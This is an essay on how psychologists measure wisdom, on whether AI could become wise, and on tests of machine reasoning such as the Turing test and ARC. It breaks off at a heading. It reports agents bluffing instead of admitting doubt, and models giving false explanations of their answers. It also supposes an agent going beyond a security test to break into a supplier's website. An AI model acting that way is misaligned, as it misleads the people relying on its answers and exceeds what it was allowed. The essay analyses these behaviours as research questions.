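Psychologists only began to measure wisdom itself in the 1980s. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) describe the best-known method, which their group in Berlin developed. They define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Like expertise in chess, it takes long practice to acquire, but its problems have no single correct answer.

Participants first practise thinking aloud. An interviewer then describes an invented person's problem, such as a fourteen-year-old girl who absolutely wants to move out of her family home immediately, and asks what she, or anyone else, should consider and do. The researchers record and transcribe each answer, and trained judges rate it from 1 to 7 on five criteria. Staudinger and colleagues printed one highly rated answer. The table sets parts of it beside the criteria they seem to fit best, though the judges rated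 the answer as a whole.

| Criterion | What it covers | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Human nature, relationships, how lives develop | She may want to leave because of violence or abuse, or because of the emotions of adolescence |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways to give advice, weigh goals and handle conflicts | In a serious case, help her leave at once; otherwise talk to her and her parents, then consider a temporary separation |
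| Lifespan contextualism | A person's age, family, culture and time in history | Girls of fourteen are more grown up than they were twenty years ago |
| Value relativism | Tolerance for other people's values and priorities | Look for a compromise between the girl and her parents |
| Uncertainty | The limits of what anyone can know, and ways to cope with them | Circumstances and attitudes will probably change, so leave room to revise any solution |

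Someone who replied only that a fourteen-year-old cannot live alone would score badly because the reply, though usually true, ignores the possibility that she is in danger at home. Value relativism has limits, since Baltes and Staudinger also expect a wise person to care about virtue and the common good.

An answer counts as wise only if it scores above 5 on every criterion. Few people do that well. Clinical psychologists, who discuss such problems for a living, did better than other professionals but averaged only 3.8, just below the middle of the scale.

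To check whether their wisdom test simply favoured psychologists, the Berlin group had a panel of people from outside psychology choose the wisest of 156 public figures. None of the 21 finalists was a psychologist, but they did at least as well as the clinical psychologists, and better on a problem about a friend who is threatening suicide. This is good evidence that the criteria match what other people recognise as wisdom. However, public figures are used to speaking about serious matters, and both the panel and the judges may have been impressed by how well they spoke.

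### Balance and moral aims

Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist, put more emphasis on what a person uses knowledge for. In his 1998 balance theory, wisdom means using tacit knowledge to achieve a common good by balancing one's own interests, those of other people, and those of something larger, such as a town. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people pick up without formal teaching and often can't put into words.

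On this account, the bookkeeper should have weighed the firm's cash against the haulier's livelihood and the trust that the town's businesses depend on. Sternberg also considers how a person responds to circumstances. The bookkeeper could have adapted to the shortage by paying everyone a little late, tried to change it by renegotiating the loan, or left for another firm. She was unwise by Sternberg's definition because she considered only the firm's cash, however good her arithmetic was.

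The theory explains well how a very intelligent person can be a fool or a villain, but it is hard to turn into a test. Baltes and Staudinger described it in 2000 as largely theoretical. Somebody has to decide what the common good is, and the instruction to balance interests does not specify how much weight each should get.

In 2019 a group of researchers that included Igor Grossmann met to look for common ground on wisdom, and they published a shared model the next year. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) summarises the model as a combination of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and moral aims. In this model, a wise person considers several perspectives, tries to reconcile them, adapts to the situation and knows the limits of her knowledge. Her aims are to find the truth, to balance her own interests with other people's, and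 to recognise the humanity she shares with people outside her group. The metacognitive part of the model has also influenced proposals for wise machines.

Grossmann had already developed a test along similar lines. Participants read about a conflict, such as a quarrel described in a letter to an advice column, and predict how it will develop and why. Trained coders rate the answers on six points:

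- whether they take the perspectives of the people involved
- whether they expect things to change
- whether they foresee more than one outcome
- whether they admit uncertainty
- whether they look for compromise
- whether they look for a resolution

Most of these ratings concern how a person thinks, and a con artist could do well on them because he has to understand his victim's perspective and prepare for several outcomes. The Berlin criteria have a similar weakness, and Baltes and Staudinger considered adding a separate criterion for the intention to benefit oneself and others. So a high score on either test is fairly good evidence that someone thinks carefully about human problems, but much weaker evidence that they have good aims.

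### How wisdom scores relate to intelligence and age

If wisdom were just intelligence applied to life, wisdom and intelligence scores should rise together. A correlation measures how closely they do, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and is negative if one score falls as the other rises. Dong and colleagues combined results from 17 groups of participants to compare wisdom with intelligence, and from 98 groups to compare wisdom with age.

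| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Questionnaires about oneself | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Performance on problems | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Berlin problems only | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Grossmann's conflicts only | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Even the highest correlation between intelligence and wisdom, 0.22, is modest. If someone is more intelligent than 98 per cent of people, the best guess is that she would do better than about 67 per cent of people on the Berlin problems. Crystallized intelligence had a correlation of 0.21 with wisdom and fluid intelligence only 0.07, so knowledge seems to matter more than quick reasoning.

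Imperfect tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If only 70 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores and 90 per cent of that in intelligence scores reflected real differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.28. That is still weak enough that many intelligent people could be unwise.

Age has almost no relationship with wisdom in these data. Baltes and Staudinger reported four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found no trend between about 25 and 75. Scores may decline after 75, and a separate study suggested that they rise between about 15 and 25. But all these studies compared different people at different ages. If older generations had less schooling, that difference could hide a gain that individuals make as they age.

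Baltes and Staudinger still hoped to find more old people among the very highest scorers. They saw some sign of this among people whose lives had given them suitable experience, and predicted that the "world record" in wisdom might belong to someone in their sixties. But *How to measure wisdom* (2013), by Judith Glück and colleagues, compared four measures, including the Berlin problems, and found that the top quarter of scorers on each were no older than everyone else. On one questionnaire, they were significantly younger.

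### Biases that intelligence does and does not reduce

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied whether intelligent people avoid common errors of reasoning, and found that it depends on the error.

Suppose someone learns that all living things need water and that roses need water, and concludes that roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because some things that need water may not be alive. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion. More intelligent people are better at noticing the mistake.

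Intelligence helps much less with myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same facts about an American car on sale in Germany, and only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were about as biased as the rest. Stanovich and West also found that intelligence gave little or no protection against the sunk cost effect, where people continue with a bad plan because they have already spent money on it, or against anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate.

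Their explanation is that intelligence helps people correct themselves once they notice they need to. A student who saw both car problems would probably spot the inconsistency, but each student saw only one. People are told to reason carefully on intelligence tests, but usually not in daily life.

One objection is that university students differ too little in intelligence for its effects to show. That may weaken some of the results, but intelligence did make a difference when students judged arguments about conclusions they believed. However, a broad test of rational thinking that Stanovich and colleagues later developed correlates quite strongly with intelligence. So the evidence supports a gap between intelligence and avoiding particular biases, but not between intelligence and rationality in general. One of these biases, myside bias, is important for wisdom because all the main accounts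 of wisdom include taking other people's views seriously.

### Whether the tests measure one thing

A more basic problem is that measures of wisdom agree poorly with each other. Dong and colleagues report that correlations between them are usually 0.20 to 0.40, much lower than one would expect for tests of the same thing.

Questionnaires are the most suspect measure of wisdom, because wise people know their faults and may rate themselves lower than foolish people do. In the study by Glück and colleagues, people mostly rated themselves in the upper half of the questionnaires' scales, while judges mostly scored them in the lower half on the Berlin problems. Some questionnaires also give higher scores to people who like to present themselves well. Scores on one that asks about a specific quarrel with a friend barely correlate with this tendency (0.01).

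People who rate themselves as wise tend to have high self-esteem, with a correlation of 0.33. When wisdom is measured by performance on problems, its correlation with self-esteem is only 0.03. Self-rating questionnaires may therefore mostly pick out people who are satisfied with themselves.

Dong and colleagues reply that the two kinds of test capture different aspects of wisdom. A problem set by an interviewer shows how wise someone can be when she tries hard, while on a questionnaire she reports how she usually behaves. They also found that both kinds of score rise with openness to new ideas and with a sense of personal growth. This is a reasonable defence, but many traits correlate with openness, so the finding does not show that the tests share anything more specific.

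Glück and Nic Weststrate give a similar reply in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022). They treat wisdom as a combination of parts, such as knowledge, curiosity and concern for others, and say that tests weight these parts differently. That would explain why tests of thinking correlate more strongly with intelligence. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can explain almost any disagreement between tests by different weights. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (2020), Glück admits that validating a test can be partly circular. For example, if a test shows wisdom declining steadily with age, researchers might reject it only because they already believe that wisdom doesn't decline that way.

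Staudinger and colleagues tested whether wisdom is anything more than intelligence, personality and knowledge. They gave 125 adults in Berlin three wisdom problems and 33 other measures, including tests of intelligence, personality, creativity and thinking style. Openness predicted wisdom best, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for vocabulary and 0.29 for the visual-pattern test.

All 33 measures together explained about half of the differences in wisdom scores. Even this is probably an overestimate, because in a group of 125 people, 33 measures unrelated to wisdom would explain about 27 per cent by chance. The usual correction lowers the estimate to about a third. After the researchers accounted for all 33 measures, a person's scores on two of the wisdom problems still helped to predict the score on the remaining one, explaining a further 7 to 25 per cent of the differences.

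The wisdom problems thus measure something in common that the other tests don't. It could be wisdom, or it could be a talent for talking through a problem in front of an interviewer, which all three problems required and most of the other tests didn't. The researchers counted the words in each answer, but their published analysis does not correct for length.

Even if the sceptic is right about the ingredients, a separate test may be useful. Driving well may require only eyesight, coordination, knowledge of the rules and caution, but nobody would issue a licence after testing each of these individually without also checking that the person could use them together in traffic.

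### What a partial correlation supports

In the same study, two intelligence tests alone explained 15 per cent of the differences in wisdom scores. After the researchers accounted for personality, creativity and thinking style, intelligence explained only a further 2 per cent. This does not show that intelligence hardly matters for wisdom.

A partial correlation estimates how two things go together among people who are alike in some other respect. Suppose vocabulary and openness have a correlation of 0.30, which is a made-up figure. With the real correlations of 0.34 between vocabulary and wisdom and 0.42 between openness and wisdom, the partial correlation for vocabulary is:

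(0.34 − 0.42 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.42²) × (1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.25

Whether this is a better estimate than 0.34 depends on what causes what, which the correlations alone can't establish. If openness leads people to read widely and also makes them wiser, then part of the 0.34 was misleading and should be removed. But if intelligent children enjoy new ideas more, become more open as a result, and grow wiser because of that, then the calculation removes part of what intelligence contributed.

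A small partial correlation supports the claim that an intelligence score is a poor substitute for a wisdom score, but not the claim that someone could be wise without much intelligence. Wisdom may require a certain level of intelligence, above which more of it makes little difference. In the same way, a newspaper editor must be able to read, but reading speed might be a poor predictor of which editors are good. Studies of ordinary adults include few people far below the level wisdom might require, so they cannot rule out that possibility.

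### Whether experience is enough

Fifty more years of life made no visible difference to average scores on the Berlin problems, which is strong evidence that ordinary experience is not sufficient for wisdom. But the right kind of experience seems to help. In the studies of clinical psychologists, professional background explained 15 per cent of the differences in scores that measures of intelligence and personality did not, more than any other factor. Training and practice may not explain this whole effect, because people who already think well about other people's lives may be more likely to choose that profession. The psychologists' average score was 3.8, and most of them were still far from the level that the researchers call wise.

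It is harder to say whether experience is necessary. The rise in scores between 15 and 25 fits Aristotle's argument, but teenagers' brains are also still maturing. Another Berlin experiment suggests that long experience isn't the only thing that can help. Some participants discussed a problem with someone they knew well before answering it alone, while others imagined discussing it with a person of their choice. When they also had time to reflect, both groups improved by nearly one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average score and one in the top sixth.

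The people who had a real conversation could draw on the other person's experience, but those who only imagined one received no new information, so they must have made better use of what they already knew. This suggests that many people could give wiser answers than they usually do without gaining more experience. But they could only imagine a sensible friend's advice because they had met sensible people and knew something about families and grief. So some experience seems necessary, although part of it can be other people's, and these studies don't show that it has to take decades.

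## Whether a fast-learning machine could become wise

People seem to need some experience to become wise, though part of it can be other people's. A machine that learned quickly, or had read about millions of lives, might therefore become wise quickly. Whether it could depends on what experience leaves behind in a mind. Rudolf Laine, whose essays come first in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, has a theory about this.

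### Stored judgment and search on the spot

Laine builds on a distinction from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the AI company Conjecture. A system uses direct optimisation when it searches through possible answers to the current problem and picks the best. It chooses the action *y* that maximises *R*(*x*, *y*), the expected reward of that action in situation *x*. A system uses amortised optimisation when it applies a rule, *y* = *g*(*x*), that it or somebody else distilled earlier from many past cases. Accountants amortise a cost by spreading it over many years, and amortised optimisation similarly spreads the work of finding the rule over the later cases where it is used.

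AlphaGo Zero combined two kinds of optimisation. Its network, trained on millions of games, rated the possible moves immediately, and its tree search then looked ahead from the current position. Without the search, the program was much weaker but still a strong player. Training turned the second kind of optimisation into the first, because each round fitted the network to the results of earlier searches.

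Laine thinks intelligence is mostly direct optimisation and wisdom is mostly amortised optimisation. This would explain why people want wisdom for large decisions. A plan with 12 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^12 possible versions, too many for anyone to think through. Someone whose experience narrows each step to two sensible options has only 4,096 to consider.

The experience can be other people's, and nobody has to understand it. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant women to eat shark. Shark meat contains chemicals that make birth defects more likely, but the people who kept the taboo didn't know that. Laine attributes the taboo to people copying those who do well, which can spread a useful habit even if nobody knows which habit made the difference. Nobody could have worked out the danger on the spot. If eating shark raised the risk of birth defects from 3 to 5 per cent (invented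 figures), a mother of five wouldn't notice. A modern researcher would need records of about 1,500 births to women who ate shark while pregnant and 1,500 to women who didn't to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### What the account leaves out

By this standard, a language model should be wiser than it is intelligent. On Laine's rough figures, the computation that trained GPT-4 could have generated 20 billion tokens, so a 500-token answer takes about one forty-millionth as much. Nearly all the computation behind an answer therefore happens in training. Newer models reason at length before they answer, which shifts the balance towards search, but they still rely heavily on what they have stored.

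Laine accepts much of this conclusion. He says programmers already consult models as they would a senior colleague who knows the best practice for everything. But he finds the models bad at weighing evidence, and says users currently have to do most of that themselves.

David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who helped judge the competition, thinks the account picks out the wrong feature. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, was also a product of amortised optimisation, and it was not wise. Someone can follow a tradition wisely or superstitiously, and both ways of following it are amortised. Habits also spread, as rumours do, for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Manley thinks the wise person knows why she is relying on a tradition and when to abandon it. Laine partly allows for this, since he defines a wise person as someone *good at using* the results of past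 optimisation. But then most of the wisdom lies in that skill, which stored experience alone does not explain.

Laine leaves values out on purpose. He says that "wise", like "intelligent", doesn't imply morally good, so a swindler who has mastered all the tricks of an old trade could count as wise. The bookkeeper who broke her firm's promise to the haulier could count too, if she had studied fifty years of records showing which creditors never sue. Of Aristotle's two points, Laine's account is therefore useful for the one about experience but doesn't cover the one about good aims.

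If a machine acquires judgment by distilling past cases, it needs at least enough time to produce those cases and find out how they ended. AlphaGo Zero needed only days because its games were short and the rules determined the winner.

### A proposal for wise machines

Thane Ruthenis, who won second prize, describes wisdom as rules of thumb about rules of thumb. A wise person predicts what will happen if she follows a rule, and looks for a better one if she expects a bad result. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Imagining and building wise machines*. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann.

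They begin by listing seven kinds of problem that plain optimisation cannot solve, and write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." The table pairs these problems with new examples.

| Kind of problem | Why optimisation fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | A job abroad or an ageing parent at home |
| Transformative | The choice changes what the person wants | Having a child |
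| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them probabilities | Funding an invention with no known use |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow large | Planning around the weather a month from now |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Choosing a trade to learn for the next forty years |
| Out of distribution | The case is far outside past experience | The first patients with an unknown disease |
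| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take too much computation | Playing Go perfectly |

People handle such problems with simple strategies, such as "avoid the worst case", and with stories about what causes what. These strategies often conflict, so a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies to manage them. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. "Trust your judgment" and "trust whoever knows most" are both good rules, but here they conflict. Daphne realises she doesn't understand the symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the colleague's knowledge less relevant, then accepts the colleague's view.

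Metacognition here involves finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. The bookkeeper's rule was to pay the creditors who could punish the firm and let the others wait. She could have asked why the haulier had once given credit, noticed that her rule conflicted with "keep your word", and considered what the firm would do next time it ran short.

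Johnson and colleagues think AI systems can learn the simple strategies from experience and from other people, but that metacognition is harder to train. Ordinary training scores the output, and a judge can like an answer for the wrong reasons. They suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, for example, and then to act humbly. Alternatively, developers could train the model on its answer and its explanation of the strategy together. They also propose changes to the model's design, such as a checkpoint that stops it when its confidence drops too low, a running score for the reliability of each source, and a separate module that looks for contradictions.

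To test for wisdom, they would start with dilemmas psychologists give to people, rewritten so that a model can't have seen them, and have people or other models rate the reasoning. They would add problems an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. They admit that no test can replace experience with the machine in the real world, so they want developers to introduce it slowly.

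Johnson and colleagues bring values back into their proposal only indirectly. They doubt that anyone can say which values a machine should have, so they would instead give it good ways of reasoning and a reluctance to act when an action might be harmful by one of several conflicting standards. They hope that good aims will follow, because people with wise metacognition tend to be more concerned for the common good. That is a weak basis for the hope, because most people care about others to some extent before they learn to reason well, and a machine trained on a different reward might not.

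### Slow feedback

A wise machine might also take a long time to train. In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee (2024) points out that developers can generally train a machine only for results they can evaluate. They can test many engineering designs in a simulator within minutes. But to evaluate long-term judgment, Lee says, they have to let the machine make a decision and wait years to see how it turns out. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to test people's judgment this way. Lee concludes that the first machine with general human-level ability might be very good at engineering but bad at strategy.

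In the haulier's case, the feedback was slow, rare and hard to score. Two years passed before the firm suffered for breaking its promise, and bad winters come only every few years. If the firm had closed, nobody could have been sure that keeping the promise would have saved it, and people might still disagree about what the founder's word was worth. A learner that needed a thousand rounds of such feedback, one after another, would take 2,000 years, however fast its hardware.

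Many copies of a machine could share their experience, as Sutskever imagines for his fast learner. If 10,000 copies advised 10,000 firms, and each firm had a bad winter every five years, they would see about 2,000 cases a year. Laine adds that the best copy could immediately replace all the others, while a person may need months of practice to pick up someone else's habit. Sharing experience would largely solve the problem that cases are rare, but it would not shorten the two-year wait. The copies would also learn less than they would from 2,000 independent cases, because a bad winter hits all the firms in a region at once.

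A machine could avoid much of the waiting by reading. Seth Herd, an AI-safety researcher, replied to Lee that people learn wisdom mainly by paying attention to the stories of others who succeeded or failed, and that a machine can do the same, in some ways faster. Lee called this a very good point but answered that the stories are a biased sample. People pass on events that are surprising or that confirm their beliefs, and they leave out awkward details. Lee guesses that an unwise person who studied such stories for decades might gain one standard deviation in wisdom and then level off.

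Simulation is a third way to save time. Laine suggests that language models could make war games and similar exercises cheap by playing the decision-makers, which might reveal options nobody had considered. But a machine would learn the right lesson from a simulated haulier only if whoever built the simulator already knew how hauliers react to broken promises.

Herd's reply seems the strongest of the three, because a machine can learn from results that people have already waited to see. But this works only if the machine can read the human record. A near-blank learner without that record would have to wait for its own results, so Lee's argument is strongest against the kind of machine Byrnes has in mind. The record may also become less useful. Laine argues that stored judgment matters less when the world changes quickly, as it did after the industrial revolution, and AI may speed up change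 again.

Chris Leong, another prize-winner, is more optimistic. He thinks a "wisdom explosion" is plausible, by analogy with an intelligence explosion, in which machines build ever more intelligent machines. The analogy is weak where feedback is slow. Tests can show within hours whether a machine's successor writes better code, but it may take years to learn whether it gives better advice about a marriage or a war.

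### Tests of social judgment and self-knowledge

Language models have read much of the human record, so testing them gives some idea of how much judgment a machine can get from reading. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people, though the human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests and not from a side-by-side comparison. The result is good evidence that models know what people consider a sensible reaction to someone's anger or grief, but weaker evidence about how they would treat an angry person over several months.

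Models do less well on tests of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students. The people took up to five hours to answer 153 questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best model scored 66.8, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7. The median model scored 57.9, below the high-school students' 62.7.

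One part of the test measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts the model's answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. A model that is always 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time is off by 30 points and scores 70. A model that is right only 10 per cent of the time can still score 100 if its stated confidence is also 10 per cent.

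Even the lowest-scoring group of people did 18.1 per cent better than the median model on metacognition overall. This is relevant to wisdom, though one of the three parts is a questionnaire on which models and people rate themselves, which is a poor way to measure wisdom in people. The gap in self-awareness was larger, at 50.6 per cent, but it means less because half of that comparison is about recognising one's own writing, for which the researchers assigned people full marks after a pilot study.

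The social results are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9 per cent on social awareness. They also say it beat people on only one individual skill, guessing whether a text came from a test or from real use. That skill isn't social, so the two statements can hardly both be true. The study may also underestimate current models, since none it tested is newer than GPT-5, from August 2025.

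A machine can register uncertainty without reporting it. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AI agents, language models that can search the web and use other tools. The researchers gave the agents questions on which the evidence conflicted, either with itself or with what the model already believed. They recorded whether the agent noticed a conflict, whether it then took a further step to resolve it, and whether it expressed any remaining doubt when its final answer was wrong.

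Some agents were good at noticing, such as Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 90 out of 100 on one set of difficult search questions. But the agents that answered most accurately were the least likely to admit doubt when they were wrong. Across agents and tasks, the fitted rate at which they did so fell from about 38 per cent at low accuracy to under 10 per cent at high accuracy.

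Sun and colleagues suggest that the scoring may be the cause. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent that is 30 per cent sure of its answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so training on these scores teaches it to bluff. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points on average, and saying "I don't know" would score higher.

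The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. On one set of questions, GPT-5's admissions rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently already express doubt. But the measure counts only wrong answers, so an agent that hedged every answer would score 100 per cent, and the increase doesn't prove that GPT-5 had learned when to doubt. The study also doesn't compare GPT-5 with humans, and many human experts bluff too.

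### Poor judgment or badly chosen rewards

An agent can also do harm by going beyond its instructions. Suppose a company asks an agent to test the security of the company's own website, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's website. The cause could be poor judgment, a badly chosen reward or both. Similarly, the bookkeeper may not have known how much the haulier's trust mattered, or may have known but not cared.

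If the agent mistook the supplier's website for part of the test, it lacked knowledge, and clearer information or more experience might be enough to keep this from happening again. But if its training had rewarded it for finding weaknesses no matter whose website they were on, more of the same training would only make it better at breaking in.

Researchers could test between the explanations by explicitly telling the agent that the supplier's website is off limits and seeing whether it stops. The agent has probably learned the rule against breaking into other people's property, because its language model was trained on many warnings against it. Herd may be right that a machine can learn from the human record what a wise person would do, but the machine also has to be motivated to do it.

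### The case against wise AI

Oscar Delaney, another entrant in the AI Impacts competition, tentatively argued that developers should build AI that reasons carefully and openly instead of trying to make it wise. He thinks wisdom is more intuitive than carefully reasoned. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith. The first very capable AI systems may propose actions with enormous consequences, and people must be able to check the reasons for them.

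The argument depends on his definition. Daphne's wisdom consisted largely of steps she could explain, and Johnson and colleagues expect a machine with good metacognition to be easier to understand for the same reason. If it lowers its confidence because it noticed a gap in its knowledge, it can report the gap. But they acknowledge that people may invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and that AI systems sometimes give false explanations of their answers. So a machine that explains itself well could be persuasive without being easier to check.

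Manley shares Delaney's worry about insights without visible reasoning, and recommends that Laine's readers also read Delaney's essays. Laine would answer that "people tried many things and this one worked" is a perfectly good reason. That answer is convincing for frequent decisions. If a doctor's hunches about which patients will get worse overnight have been right 180 times out of 200, a hospital should listen to her even if she can't explain them, and it could judge a machine's hunches the same way.

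Delaney's objection is much stronger when decisions are rare and their results take years to appear. AlphaGo Zero could check its network's initial estimate of a move by searching ahead. A government that asks a machine whether to sign a treaty can't try out the alternatives. It may not know for thirty years whether the advice was good, and until then it can judge the advice only by the reasons the machine gives.

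## What would show human-level reasoning

Reasoning is easier to test than wisdom. An examiner can often set a problem and check the answer soon after, whereas a government may wait thirty years to learn whether a machine gave it good advice. Researchers still disagree about which tests to use. They have proposed typed conversation, unfamiliar puzzles, batteries of ability tests, unsolved problems in mathematics, and jobs that take a skilled person days.

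### Passing for a person

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Typed questions can cover almost any subject, and the machine's appearance doesn't count against it.

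In one of Turing's sample questions, the machine has to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds it answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. Turing probably made the mistake on purpose, because an instant, correct answer would have revealed the machine. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

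Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a version of the game at the University of California San Diego and released their results in 2025. The nearly 500 participants were students and paid online volunteers. An interrogator chatted with a person and a language model side by side, usually for five minutes, and then had to pick the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports how often interrogators picked the machine.

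| System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 much more often than that, but only when its prompt described a particular kind of person to play. Turing had forecast only 30 per cent, which both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached without being given a character. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, fell seven percentage points short.

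Bergen thinks the successful models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. ELIZA, a program with almost no ability to reason, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which supports his view. An interrogator could make the test harder by teaching both the human and the AI a new card game and asking each for a move, but then most of the evidence of reasoning would come from the card game.

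Language models have learned from a vast number of human conversations, so the imitation game tests them on something they have been heavily trained to do. Passing it would be much more impressive for a machine that had learned from only as much language as a child hears.

### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, objects to tests that score only skill. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a single task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

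generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are anything the system had at the start that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution it could not take directly from its training examples.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One started with no useful knowledge and needed 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 2. The other started with a strategy worth 0.5 and needed 0.7 units of experience, so it scores 0.5. The first program learned four times as efficiently.

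Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can compute. The ARC puzzles try to control them instead. A puzzle gives only a few examples, and solving it should need only the kind of knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Here is an invented puzzle in which letters are colours, # is grey and dots are black:

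```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
R....   RRRRR     .....   .....     ..G..   ?
.....   .....     G.#..   GG#..     .....   ?
B..#.   BBB#.     .R..#   .RRR#     R#...   ?
```

Each colour spreads to the right until it reaches a grey square or the edge. In the test, green fills the rest of its row, and red stays where it is. Most people would work this out in seconds, although they have never seen this exact rule before.

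According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the original ARC-AGI-1 collection and about 300 seconds on one in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 under a tight limit on computation. In February 2026 a much larger system, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, solved about 85 per cent.

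That score may partly reflect practice. ARC stores its colours as numbers, and while working on a puzzle, Gemini correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, though the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. The foundation concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. It also suspects that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, on purpose or by accident. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles can do well on a hidden one. By Chollet's measure, this practice should lower the model's score, but the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't account for it.

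### Games without instructions

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, uses simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different, they checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

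Players score well by learning a game in few actions. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a machine might match people on levels 1 to 3, take twice as many actions on level 4 and fail level 5. Its score would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47 per cent.

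The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games because it tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two finished. The standard for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure, but the way the foundation chose its standard makes the estimate plausible. A score near 50 per cent may therefore be about average for a person.

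The official scores, from games that the foundation keeps private, rose very quickly in 2026.

| System | Reported in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |

A different kind of learner led a preview of the test in July 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that StochasticGoose, a convolutional network that used reinforcement learning, scored highest, with 12.58 per cent. The preview was a smaller version of the test, so this score can't be compared with the later ones.

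### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

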